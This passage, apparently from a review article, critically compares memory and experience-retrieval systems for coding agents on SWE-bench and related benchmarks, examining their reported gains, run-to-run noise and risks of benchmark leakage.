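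In the second task, django-15987, the issue names a constant, `FIXTURE_DIRS`. The baseline searched for it, but the agent with both kinds of lessons did not. Lindenbauer and colleagues noticed that none of the lessons mentioned a constant, and suspected that the lists had biased the agent towards lower-case names. They added a line in capitals, "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA", and the agent solved the task.

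This explanation has a problem too. If neither list mentioned a constant, a lack of capitals can't be enough to cause the failure, because the agent with only the repository list solved this task. A better test would have been to add the same line in lower case. If "grandma likes pasta" also restored the solution, the capitals didn't cause the recovery.

Both repairs changed the prompt and reran the agent, and a rerun can change the outcome by itself. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs on another Django task that used identical prompts, with random sampling turned off. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run failed and the second succeeded. If CTIM-Rover, with its lessons unchanged, would solve each of its two tasks in half of its runs, there would be a one-in-four chance that both repairs appeared to work even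 if neither had any effect. Running each version ten times would have settled this at little cost.

The two cases show how a lesson could mislead an agent, and the prediction is specific enough to test. The cases can't show how often this happens or whether it explains the lower scores. Lindenbauer and colleagues call the two samples randomly chosen, but both are tasks that a memory version lost, so they give no evidence about tasks where the lessons helped.

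Larger studies of failed runs suggest that bad lessons cause some failures and chance causes many others. Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model judge found no link to memory in 171 of them (48%). With ExpeL, it found no link in 52 of 101 failures, and in another 31 the agent had followed a wrong lesson. Chen, Liu and colleagues inspected failed coding runs by hand and attributed 115 failures to memory, on 76 tasks that the agent always solved without it.

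### Would selecting the lessons help?

Lindenbauer and colleagues propose removing the size cap and using embeddings to select the lessons that match the task, preferably at every turn, but they did not test this. The closest setup they tested retrieved one similar trajectory, also using embeddings and a threshold, and solved one task fewer than the baseline.

The two cases have different implications for searching for relevant lessons. A search would probably have left out the lesson about redirects, and the word "clean" with it, because the issue was about a form field. But it would also have left out "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA", which has no bearing on any Django issue. If the researchers' reading of the second case is right, the agent is sensitive to the style of its prompt as well as to its relevance, and selecting lessons by relevance doesn't control their style.

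The CTIM-Rover paper cites *Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) as evidence for the remedy. That method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.2% to 60.0%, or about 44 more tasks. This large gain came from a different kind of memory. A model invented tasks from documentation, attempted them, and wrote new instructions to match what it had done. The agent then retrieved pieces of these trajectories at every step, from a store of about 10,000. The result supports retrieving examples throughout a run, but it is little evidence about choosing among 16 general lessons.

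There is also evidence that showing every lesson isn't the main problem. Lee and colleagues tested a memory that takes up to three lessons from each past run and never merges or deletes any. An agent that saw all of them averaged 87.0, well above its scores without memory and with ExpeL, where the model keeps revising its list of lessons. The tests mostly used games and simulated apps in which the same kinds of task recur, so lessons may transfer more easily there than between bugs.

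This fits the researchers' other suspicion, that the cap forced o1 to blend specific lessons into vague ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) had a small model rewrite a list of lessons 200 times, each time with new material from the household game that ExpeL used. The list became less useful with repeated rewriting. That procedure was harsher than CTIM-Rover's, which changed at most four lessons at a time.

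Removing the cap would make selection more necessary, because hundreds of lessons would take up much of the context. Later designs such as *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) select records by category and meaning, with reported gains. But the agent tested by Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues solved about as many tasks with the trajectory labelled as related as with no memory, so relevance wasn't enough to help that agent.

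A proper test of the remedy would keep the agent and the lessons fixed and compare providing the whole list, only the few lessons closest to the issue, and, as a control, the same number chosen at random. With 45 tasks and one run each, even a ten-point gain could be indistinguishable from noise.

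## SWE-Exp and subtask memory: designs that reported gains

CTIM-Rover showed its agent the same general lessons whatever the task. Two later designs pick a lesson to suit the task, and the papers on both report that the agent solves more issues with memory than without it. *SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the new issue as a whole with past issues, by type of error. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each stage of the work with the same stage of past tasks. Both papers tested models from 2025 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so their scores don't show how well current agents do on the benchmark.

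### What SWE-Exp takes from a past repair

SWE-Exp extends SWE-Search, an agent that uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore several approaches to the same issue. Each node of the tree is a state of the code, and each branch is an action, such as a search or an edit. The agent divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried.

To build the store, Chen, Lin and colleagues ran SWE-Search on SWE-bench Verified and kept both the successful and failed trajectories. They then gave each trajectory, with its issue and reference patch, to a language model, which wrote a short record. For a successful repair, the record describes in a sentence or two how the agent understood the problem and lists up to three general reasons why the fix worked. For a failed repair, it describes how the agent should have understood the problem and, if the agent found the right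 place in the code, what was wrong with its edit.

This produces comprehension lessons, which are about reading the problem, and modification lessons, which are about changing the code. One modification lesson is that a method with optional parameters should not overwrite valid inputs when it fills in defaults. The prompts tell the model not to name specific functions or variables, so that lessons can transfer between projects. The model did not always comply, and one record from Sphinx, a documentation generator, names the method `find_obj`.

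### How a record reaches the agent

SWE-Exp labels each past issue with a type of error, such as "VariableReferenceError", and a sentence on when such errors arise. It embeds both, labels the new issue in the same way, and finds the ten closest past issues by cosine similarity. A language model then reads the ten and picks the most useful one. Its prompt requires it to choose at least one, so the agent receives a record even when none fits.

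Comparing types of error could match similar bugs that are described in different words. In the toy example, the midnight bug and the Tokyo bug might both get the label "TimezoneConversionError". But the model writes the label from the issue text alone, so it has to infer the cause from the symptom.

SWE-Exp then has a model adapt the record by rewriting the comprehension lesson for the new issue and naming the most likely place in the codebase to start. This extra round of reasoning about the new issue might help even if the old record were irrelevant. An irrelevant-memory control would have measured this, but Chen, Lin and colleagues don't report one.

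Two agents share the rest of the work. The Instructor reads the history so far, decides whether the next step is to search, view, modify or finish, and writes an instruction. The Assistant turns the instruction into one tool call, such as finding a function or replacing text. Chen, Lin and colleagues split the roles because the original agent kept searching and seldom edited. The Instructor receives the comprehension lessons. When it asks for an edit, a model uses the modification lessons to rewrite the instruction before the Assistant acts on it.

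In one Django issue, every checkbox in a group appeared ticked because the checkbox component changed a dictionary of settings that the whole group shared. Without memory, the agent patched the group, but with a lesson from memory about methods that alter their inputs, it patched the checkbox component, where the fault was.

Lessons could also mislead the Instructor. In early versions, the Instructor cited the comprehension lesson in its reasoning and kept following it even after seeing enough of the code to tell that the lesson was misleading. Chen, Lin and colleagues got better results when they left the lesson in the context but didn't require the Instructor to use it.

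### Matching by stage of work

Two issues can look alike but need different work. Shen and colleagues give the example of "Fix Login Button", which is probably a fault in the interface code, and "Fix Login Timeout", which probably requires debugging a server or a database. "Modify Search Bar" looks less like "Fix Login Button", but both may need the same edit to the code that responds to a click. A search that compares whole issues would therefore give an agent fixing the button the timeout record and miss the search-bar record.

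Their agent therefore divides each task into stages of four types: analyse, reproduce, edit and verify. At the start of a stage it writes a short description of its immediate objective, with keywords. A record is a triple $m = (z, d, e)$, where $z$ is the type of stage, $d$ the description and $e$ the lesson. When the agent begins a stage of type $z$ with description $d$, the system retrieves

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in S,\; m.z = z} \cos\big(E(d),\, E(m.d)\big)$$

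where $S$ is the store and $E$ is the embedding model. In words, it discards every record from a different type of stage and takes the closest of the rest. The agent then sees that record's lesson at the start of the stage.

When the stage ends, the agent's model judges whether the stage went well and writes a new lesson, either a pattern to follow or a mistake to avoid. The lesson leaves out details such as file paths. The model has no access to the reference patch or the hidden tests.

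This design also improves on SWE-Bench-CL's module, which searches only once, at the start. In this design, the agent writes its query for the editing stage after it has analysed the bug, so the query can name the cause.

In one SymPy task, multiplying a polynomial by `x` worked, but multiplying `x` by the polynomial did not. With whole-task memory, the agent retrieved general advice about parameters and edge cases and failed. With stage-by-stage memory, it retrieved a lesson that when `a*b` works and `b*a` fails, the cause may be a missing "reflected" method, which Python calls on the right-hand object. For the editing stage, it retrieved a lesson to have that method reuse the existing multiplication code, and it solved the task.

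Other systems also use stages. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues divide each record into four phases but retrieve it whole. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes PMCoder, a later system in which the current phase of work affects what the agent retrieves.

### Gains over the same agent without memory

With Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-Exp solved 73.0% of the tasks. Two other agents using the same model, SWE-agent and OpenHands, solved 66.6% and 70.4%, but they differ from SWE-Exp in much more than memory. The closest available baseline, SWE-Search, solved 70.8%, which is 2.2 points, or 11 tasks, below SWE-Exp.

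Even this gap may not be due to memory, because SWE-Exp also added the split between Instructor and Assistant. Chen, Lin and colleagues ran SWE-Exp without records only on a weaker model, DeepSeek-V3. There SWE-Search solved 35.4% of the tasks, SWE-Exp without records 37.8% (the paper also gives 37.2%) and the full SWE-Exp 42.0%. Memory accounts for 4.2 to 4.8 points of the 6.6-point gain, and the other changes for about 2. If the other changes added as much with Claude 4 Sonnet, they would explain nearly the whole gap there.

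The paper reports no repeat runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for the difference between two single runs. The Claude result is about one standard deviation of that difference from zero, and the DeepSeek memory effect is about two.

The evidence for stage-by-stage memory is stronger, because Shen and colleagues ran every configuration three times on four models. They also counted the steps spent writing lessons toward the agent's step limit. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

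| Model | No memory | Whole-task memory | Stage-by-stage memory | Gain over no memory | Margin over whole-task memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3% | 37.8% | 41.9% | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 55.1% | 60.3% | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2% | 51.1% | 56.1% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.5% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 51.4% | 51.8% | 56.0% | 4.7 | 4.2 |

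The smallest gain, 2.3 points on Claude 4 Sonnet, is about three standard errors from zero. The mean margin over whole-task memory is about 21 tasks out of 500. Whole-task memory gained less than half a point on average, which fits with CTIM-Rover's lack of any gain. The whole-task system was Shen and colleagues' own version of ReasoningBank, a method that writes general lessons after each task. They had more reason to tune their own design than ReasoningBank, so the margin may be somewhat too large.

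A third design, *MemGovern* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), draws on repairs by human developers. GPT-5.1 turned about 150,000 GitHub issues and their merged fixes into 135,000 "experience cards" after duplicates were removed. The agent searches only the part of each card that describes the symptoms; the rest gives the cause, the fix strategy and a way to verify the fix. The agent can search at any point, sees ten previews and opens the cards that look useful.

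MemGovern raised SWE-agent's score with all eight models tested, by 2.4 to 9.4 points. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. The paper's headline gain is 4.65 points, although the eight gains it lists average 5.1. The paper reports no repeat runs, so any one of the 3-point gains could be noise, but gains with all eight models would be very unlikely if MemGovern's cards had no effect.

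SWE-Exp and stage-by-stage memory both helped least with the strongest model they used, Claude 4 Sonnet, which had fewer unsolved tasks to begin with. Newer models probably have even less room to improve, and they may already know many of the answers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without access to the code, and looked for details in its answers that could not have come from the prompt. Every model tested showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall the patch or the tests for more than 18%.

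### Which parts produce the gain

Chen, Lin and colleagues removed parts of SWE-Exp one at a time, again with DeepSeek-V3.

| Version of SWE-Exp | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 42.0% |
| One agent in place of Instructor and Assistant | 39.8% |
| No modification lessons | 39.4% |
| No comprehension lessons | 38.8% |
| Record chosen by similarity alone | 38.2% |
| Raw issue and reference patch in place of lessons | 36.0% |
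| No records | 37.2% or 37.8% |

When the system chose its record by embedding similarity alone, it solved at most five more tasks than with no records, so embedding search added almost nothing by itself in this experiment. The gain depended on a language model reading the ten candidates and choosing between them. Most versions differ by only 2 to 4 points, and the results appear to come from single runs, so the order of the middle rows means little.

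In one design, giving the agent a raw issue with its patch worked no better than giving it no memory. The other two designs also did better with lessons than with raw material. Shen and colleagues' agent solved 52.2% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories from past stages, and 56.1% with lessons. Wang, Cheng and colleagues found that unprocessed pull requests and patches helped only some models, while the same number of cards helped more consistently. CTIM-Rover did slightly better with a past trajectory than with lessons alone, but those lessons were not selected for the task.

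For stage-by-stage memory, the filter on the type of stage seems to matter most. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 53.2% of tasks when the prompt told it to work in stages but gave it no memory, 53.8% with memory but no filter, and 56.1% with both. Memory therefore added about three solved tasks when lessons could come from any stage and about 14 when they came from the same type of stage. This is the most direct evidence that matching by stage helps. However, Shen and colleagues don't say how often they ran the version without the filter, and if they ran it once, the filter's 2.3-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors.

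They also report that memory helps most on hard tasks, measuring difficulty by the number of steps the agent took without memory. The success rate rose from 35.5% to 44.2% on the third of tasks with the longest runs, but by only 1.8 points on the third with the shortest. Some of this difference would appear even without memory, since a run can be long because it went wrong by chance, and a second attempt at the same task would on average go better. Sorting the tasks by the length of a separate run without memory would remove this bias.

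### More records in the prompt, more records in the store

SWE-Exp did best with a single record in the prompt, solving 42.0% of tasks, compared with 39.8% with two records and 39.0% with four. Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that extra records distract the agent or contradict each other. This is plausible, but the gap between one record and two is 11 tasks, and two identical runs might differ by about that much. If they chose one record after seeing these results, the 42.0% is the best of five tries and probably a little too high.

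SWE-Exp tested its agent with zero to four records, and the agent solved 131 tasks in all five settings, about two thirds of the number it solved in an average setting. The paper interprets the tasks solved in only one setting as a sign that each extra record helps with particular issues. But when Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents five times without changing anything, one agent solved 63.5% of tasks on average and 49.1% in all five runs, a ratio of 77%. Another solved 34.4% on average and 15.5% in all five, a ratio of 45%. SWE-Exp's two thirds lies between these ratios, so changing the number of records may have affected which tasks were solved no more than rerunning the agent would.

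A larger store seems to help. Chen, Lin and colleagues grew theirs by 100 records at a time and tested it on 75 tasks. The score rose until the store held about 300 records, then fluctuated by 1 or 2 points, which is about one task. Shen and colleagues started each run with an empty store and compared one run with the plain agent as the store filled. The agent with memory was slightly behind over the first 200 tasks, then ahead by 3 tasks over the next 100, 9 over the following 100 and 10 over the last 100. The instruction to work in stages was there from the start, so the growing gain is good evidence that the records themselves help.

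*MemGovern* attributes its gains to well-prepared cards "rather than sheer data exposure". The comparison with raw records suggests that quality matters. However, results also improved steadily as Wang, Cheng and colleagues increased the share of cards available to the agent from 10% to 100%. They did not compare a small store of good cards with a large store of poor ones, so the experiments don't show that quality matters more than quantity.

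### Where the records came from

All three pools could contain records that an agent would not have had when the issue was new.

| Design | Source of records | Reference fix used to write them? | Can they postdate the task? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Exp | SWE-Search's attempts at the same benchmark | Yes | Yes, if from another repository | No repeats reported |
| Stage-by-stage memory | The agent's own earlier tasks in the same test | No | Yes | Three |
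| MemGovern | Public GitHub issues and fixes | Yes | No exclusion stated | No repeats reported |

SWE-Exp excludes records from the target's own repository if their issues came after the target. This blocks the most likely leak, since a record from another project is much less likely to contain the answer. The stated rule doesn't cover the record of the target task itself. SWE-Exp presumably excludes that too, since otherwise the search would tend to rank it first and the score would be far higher.

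Some of the gain from stage-by-stage memory may come from leaked fixes. Shen and colleagues shuffled the 500 tasks for each run, so the agent might reach a newer issue before an older one from the same project. The newer issue's code already contains the older fix, so the agent could write a lesson based on that fix and later use it on the older issue. The chance of this rises as the store fills, so leaks could also explain part of the growth in the gain. Whole-task memory has the same weakness, so the 4.2-point margin over it is more reliable than the 4.7-point gain over no memory. Lessons leave out file paths, which makes a direct leak less likely.

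The risk of overlap with the benchmark is greatest for MemGovern. Its cards come from active GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a threshold that Django and the benchmark's other well-known projects would meet. Wang, Cheng and colleagues describe no step that removes those projects, issues newer than the target, or the benchmark's own 500 issues. The cards leave out repository names, so an overlap would be hard to spot by reading them. In one of their examples, Django's web responses mishandle memoryview objects, a type of binary data, and the agent retrieves a card that advises handling them. The card may describe this bug or a similar one elsewhere. Searching the 135,000 cards for the benchmark's 500 fixes would show whether any are included.

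*MemGuard* (2026) tests another way of managing an agent's memory and uses a cleaner procedure. It ran Qwen-3.5-Plus once through all 2,294 SWE-bench issues in the order users reported them, and withheld the reference patches and hidden tests from every part of the system. MemGuard and ReasoningBank, the method it was compared with, used the same two random seeds. They were tied after the first fifth of the issues, and MemGuard was 2.96 points ahead at the end. Running stage-by-stage memory in the same chronological order would show how much of its gain depends on lessons from issues reported later.

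## SWE-ContextBench: the right past task against a wrong one

SWE-Exp, stage-by-stage memory and MemGovern all searched stores in which no record was labeled as the right one for a task. When such a system gains little, its search may have missed a useful record, or the store may not have contained one. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Hu and Wu, 2026) labels one past task as related to each new task. This makes it possible to compare giving the agent that task's record directly, called oracle retrieval, with letting the agent find a record itself.

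### How the benchmark pairs tasks

SWE-ContextBench has 1,100 past tasks, each with the trajectory of an agent that attempted it, and 376 new tasks. The tasks cover 51 repositories and nine programming languages. The past tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Fewer than 1,100 of them may be distinct, because Lite and Verified share 93 tasks according to *OrcaLoca* (2025), a study of how agents find the code that needs changing.

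Zhu and colleagues found new tasks by searching each past task's GitHub issue and pull request for references to other issues and pull requests, which they then turned into tasks. Each new task has the issue text, the repository before the fix, and the tests the developers added with the fix. A developer's reference is better evidence that two tasks are related than a shared file, which was the criterion in SWE-Bench-CL.

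The results below come from the smaller Lite set, which has 300 past tasks and 99 new ones from the same 12 Python projects. Django accounts for 36 of the new tasks and SymPy for 26. The past trajectories are runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether those runs had solved their tasks, arguing that real development also leaves partial and failed fixes behind. The related record an agent retrieves may therefore describe a fix that didn't work.

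### Five conditions

The agent attempted the 99 new tasks under five conditions. In one, it had no past experience. In two others, it could browse the whole pool, either as full trajectories or as summaries, and use whatever it chose. In the last two, it received the related past task, again as a trajectory or as a summary. The trajectories average about 24,800 words, and the summaries, which are the closing sections of the trajectories, average about 200.

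| Condition | Tasks solved (of 99) | Patches that could not be applied | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past experience | 26 (26.3%) | 3 | 382 s |
| Free choice of trajectories | 26 (26.3%) | 2 | 407 s |
| Related trajectory | 27 (27.3%) | 4 | 399 s |
| Free choice of summaries | 22 (22.2%) | 7 | 377 s |
| Related summary | 34 (34.3%) | 6 | 357 s |

Each task is worth about one percentage point. The agent solved eight more tasks when given the related summary, one more when given the related trajectory, and four fewer when it chose the summaries itself. Zhu and colleagues conclude that past experience helps when it is both compact and correctly selected.

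SWE-ContextBench counts a task as solved if the tests for the new behaviour pass. The usual SWE-bench rule also requires the existing tests to keep passing. With the related summary, the agent's patches broke at least one existing test on 14 tasks, compared with 11 without memory. If the extra breakages fell on tasks counted as solved, the gain under SWE-bench's rule would be smaller than eight tasks.

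Average savings were small, with the related summary cutting the time per task by about 7% and the cost from $0.79 to $0.77. Zhu and colleagues report a much larger saving, over 60% of the time, on the tasks that took longest without memory. As with the hard tasks in Shen and colleagues' study, part of that saving would probably appear without any memory, because each task was placed in that group on the basis of a single slow run. The related summary was the fastest and cheapest in the first version of the paper, but the related trajectory was in the later version, which uses a larger benchmark.

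### Why the agent's own choices did worse

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to wrongly chosen summaries misleading the agent. When the agent chose summaries itself, it found the related one for only 36% of the tasks. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, whose agent searched the same pool, got 35% for summaries and 22% for trajectories.

As a rough estimate, if the related summary helps the agent solve eight more tasks in 99, finding it for 36 tasks should add about three. The agent solved four fewer instead, so the wrong summaries it chose for the other 63 tasks would have to account for a loss of about seven. At its usual rate it would have solved about 17 of those 63, so the wrong summaries would have to make it fail about four in every ten tasks it could otherwise solve. That is hard to believe, because Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues' agent solved about as many tasks with an unrelated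 summary as with none.

Patches that could not be applied may also explain the loss. There were four more of them in this condition than without memory, and the whole loss was four tasks. An agent that follows the wrong old fix should produce a patch that applies but fails the tests. The agent might have failed all four of these tasks anyway, but if it would have solved them, the unapplied patches account for the difference without any misleading advice.

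Chance could also explain the loss of four tasks. The five conditions took 495 runs, so the agent attempted each of the 99 tasks once per condition. Scaled to 99 tasks, the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 points for the difference between two single runs, and a loss of four tasks is only about 4 points. Even in the case most favourable to Zhu and colleagues' explanation, where the agent lost four tasks and gained none, chance would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. A loss of this size in a single run can't support a conclusion about the harm done by wrong summaries.

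The gain of eight is about 1.7 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence but still not decisive. It is also the largest gain among the four memory conditions, so it is probably a little higher than the true gain. With this much noise, five identical agents would produce scores at least this spread out about 15% of the time.

The noise may be smaller than this rough estimate. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues ran the agent three times without memory on the same 99 tasks, and the number solved differed by at most three. If the true variation is that small, an eight-task gain is unlikely to be luck. But the gain did not reappear in their study, where the agent solved 23 tasks both with the related summary and in the matching run without memory.

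SWE-ContextBench also lacks a control condition with irrelevant memories, which would have directly tested the claim about misleading summaries. In the free-choice conditions, the mix of right and wrong records depends on how the agent searches, and the agent could also ignore the pool.

### Match rates and solved tasks

Zhu and colleagues also loaded the 300 trajectories into four memory systems available to software developers. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from each trajectory. LangMem similarly extracts longer, self-contained statements, and it stored 997, about three per trajectory. OpenViking splits the files into chunks and indexes them. Supermemory is a cloud service whose processing is not public. The agent has to search it with the bug description before attempting a fix.

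Match@1 measures retrieval by the share of tasks for which the top-ranked record is the one labelled as related. The table gives it as a count out of 99. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues estimated the sizes.

| System | Size of one record | Cost of loading 300 trajectories | Related record ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermemory | 30 tokens | not stated | 23 (23.2%) |
| Mem0 | 12 tokens | $0.24 | 25 (25.3%) |
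| OpenViking | 246 tokens | $18.96 | 38 (38.4%) |
| LangMem | 48 tokens | $0.98 | 55 (55.6%) |

All four searches did far better than choosing a past task at random from the right project, which would find the related one for about 4 of the 99 tasks. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues point out that the measure understates how useful the searches are, because it counts any other record as a miss, even one that would have helped just as much.

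LangMem may lead partly because its records contain more detail. For a past Django task about a form that listed the same option several times, Mem0's record contains little more than the fact that options were duplicated. LangMem's also includes the kind of filter that triggered the bug and the cause, a database join that returned the same row more than once. Zhu and colleagues use this pair to argue that richer summaries improve performance, though one example can't show that the difference is general.

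SWE-ContextBench also concludes that better retrieval leads to better results on the new tasks. LangMem should be the strongest evidence for this, since it found the related record for 17 more tasks than the next system, but the paper reports no resolution rate for it. That leaves three systems to compare, two of which had nearly the same match rate.

Even with LangMem included, one run on 99 tasks would be too small to detect the expected effect of better retrieval. Suppose again that having the related summary lets the agent solve eight more tasks in 99. OpenViking found the related record for 15 more tasks than Supermemory, which should add about one solved task. LangMem found it for 32 more, which should add two or three. If the systems' resolution rates differ by much more than this, most of the difference must come from something else, such as how much text each system returns, how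 the agent uses it, or chance.

The free-choice conditions don't show a simple link between match rate and tasks solved either. By Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues' rates, the agent found the related record more often among summaries than among trajectories, but Zhu and colleagues' agent solved four fewer tasks with summaries. When given the related trajectory, which makes the match rate 100% by construction, it solved only one more task than without memory.

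Zhu and colleagues also ran five different coding agents, and conclude that the strength of the model and the way it reuses experience both affect the outcome. When a strong agent and a weak one both get the related summary, the gap between their scores mostly reflects the agents' own ability. With 99 tasks, each agent's gain over its own score without memory is as noisy as the differences above.

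### Tasks that share a fix

The larger problem is that the benchmark counts two tasks as related even when the same pull request fixed both. One pull request can resolve several issues, and SWE-bench may have used only one of them. Zhu and colleagues turned the remaining issues into new tasks and paired them with the one already in SWE-bench. According to their breakdown, at least 113 of the 376 pairs (30%) share a pull request.

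For the Lite set, the breakdown is as follows. A dash means that they state no shared pull requests for that type of link.

| How the past task leads to the new one | New tasks | Same pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Its pull request resolves several issues | 11 | 11 |
| Its pull request mentions another issue | 20 | 11 |
| Its pull request mentions another pull request | 13 | – |
| Its issue mentions another issue | 27 | 3 |
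| Its issue mentions a pull request | 9 | – |
| Several references | 9 | – |
| Found by following references from the new tasks | 10 | – |
| Total | 99 | at least 25 |

In these 25 pairs, the two tasks start from the same version of the code and have the same reference fix. Their tests should also be nearly identical, since they come from the same pull request. The only real difference is the bug report. If the past run failed, copying its patch would fail again. If it solved its task, the agent could submit the old patch unchanged and pass, which is leakage. Zhu and colleagues deleted each repository's Git history before the agent started so it couldn't find the fix there, but that doesn't remove the fix from the past trajectories.

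The shared pull requests could also help the agent by filling a gap in the task description. When a pull request resolves two issues, its tests cover both, but the new task's text describes only one. An agent working from that text alone could fix the reported bug correctly and still fail the tests for the other. The related summary describes the other issue, so it may tell the agent what else to fix. The score would then rise even though the agent had learned nothing about how to fix bugs.

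Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about a quarter of the 99 tasks without memory, which could be because some of them are badly specified. Its predecessor, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified without memory in the tests of stage-by-stage memory, but human annotators had checked those tasks. Zhu and colleagues list the lack of such checks as a key limitation of their benchmark, since nobody systematically assessed whether the descriptions are clear, the tests are correct or the tasks can be solved at all. The new tasks may also be harder.

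Shared fixes could explain the whole gain of eight tasks. If the agent solves these 25 tasks at its usual rate, it solves six or seven without memory and fails about 18, so solving eight of those would be enough. One reason for doubt is that giving the agent the related trajectory, which contains the same fix in full, gained only one task. The agent evidently does not copy an old solution whenever it has one. But a trajectory is about 120 times as long as a summary, and the useful lines may be hard to find among the failed attempts. Reporting the results separately for the 25 tasks and the other 74 would show where the gain came from, and it would require no new runs.

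Dates are another source of leakage. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that the benchmark does not require the past task to come before the new one. Text on GitHub usually mentions things that already exist, so when a past task's pull request mentions another pull request, as it does for 13 of the Lite tasks, the "new" task is usually the older of the two. If developers had already merged the new task's fix, the agent in the past run was working on code that contained the answer. A trajectory is more likely than a summary to reveal that answer, because the agent may have opened the repaired file.

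Some of this resembles real work, since users often report the same bug twice before anyone has fixed it, and an agent that remembers its attempt at the first report should do better on the second. But most people who claim that related experience helps mean that a lesson from one bug helps with a different bug. At least a quarter of the Lite tasks can't test that claim, and the published totals combine them with the rest.

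The full benchmark is large enough for a cleaner test. Removing the 113 shared-fix tasks would leave 263, and the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would then be about 2.9 points. A single run of each condition would detect a true gain of eight points, or about 2.8 standard deviations, roughly 80% of the time. The remaining pairs would also need sorting by date, which MemDev-Bench does from the start.

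## Memory Transfer Learning: lessons from other kinds of coding task

At least a quarter of the pairs in SWE-ContextBench's Lite set share a fix, so an old record there may contain the answer to the new task. A record from a different kind of task is much less likely to contain the answer, but it is also less obvious why it would help. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such records help on six coding benchmarks. Before testing the agent on one benchmark, they removed all of that benchmark's records from the store. An agent fixing a Django bug could therefore see advice from a competitive programming puzzle, but never from another SWE-bench task.

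LiveCodeBench v6 contains competitive programming problems, and Aider Polyglot contains short exercises in several languages. SWE-bench Verified contains repository bugs, and Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks. In ReplicationBench, the agent reproduces results from astrophysics papers, and in MLGym-Bench, it improves machine learning models. Kim and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark. The agent was always mini-SWE-agent, which works entirely through shell commands, and the main model was GPT-5-mini.

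### Four formats for a record

The agent first attempted every task without memory, and a language model judged whether each attempt succeeded. Kim and colleagues then saved the attempts in four formats, from the most concrete to the most general. The summary example below is invented, and the others are shortened from the paper.

| Format | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The task, then every command and its output, without the agent's reasoning | List the data folder, read `evaluate.py`, write a training script, get an error about an unknown option called `sparse` |
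| Workflow | A goal and the main commands used to reach it | Goal: put four required functions in one R file. Command: write them all to `solution.txt` |
| Summary | A description of the task and a paragraph on what happened and why | The task was to improve a house-price model. The first script crashed because it used an option that the installed library lacks |
| Insight | A title, a one-sentence description and up to three sentences of general advice | Before improving a model, read the code that scores it |

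For a failed attempt, the workflow is a sequence of commands to avoid, and the summary and insight explain what went wrong.

An insight is hard to find by searching with the new task's text, because a bug report describes a symptom and an insight describes a way of working. The system therefore has the model write a four- or five-sentence plan for the new task and embeds it. It then finds the three records with the highest cosine similarity to the plan and adds them to the agent's system prompt. Trajectories include the text of the old task, so the system compares them with the new task's text instead.

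### Results in numbers of tasks

The main results use Pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs solves it. The table converts the scores for GPT-5-mini into numbers of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No memory | Trajectory | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 100 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Aider Polyglot | 100 | 47 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
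| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 28 | 24 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench | 90 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench | 12 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 491 | 257 | 262 | 264 | 268 | 275 |

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 3.7 percentage points, from 0.523 without memory to 0.560 with insights, which corresponds to 257 and 275 tasks out of 491. The largest percentage-point gain on any benchmark was 8.3, on MLGym-Bench, which is one task out of 12. The largest gain in number of tasks was seven, on ReplicationBench.

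Two other models also did better with insights. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 266 tasks to 279, and Qwen3-Coder from 237 to 246.

A developer who runs the agent only once should expect a smaller gain. The average success rate of a single run rose by 1.9 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 2.0 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Qwen3-Coder. For GPT-5-mini, this is about 28 more successes in 1,473 runs, 16 of them on ReplicationBench.

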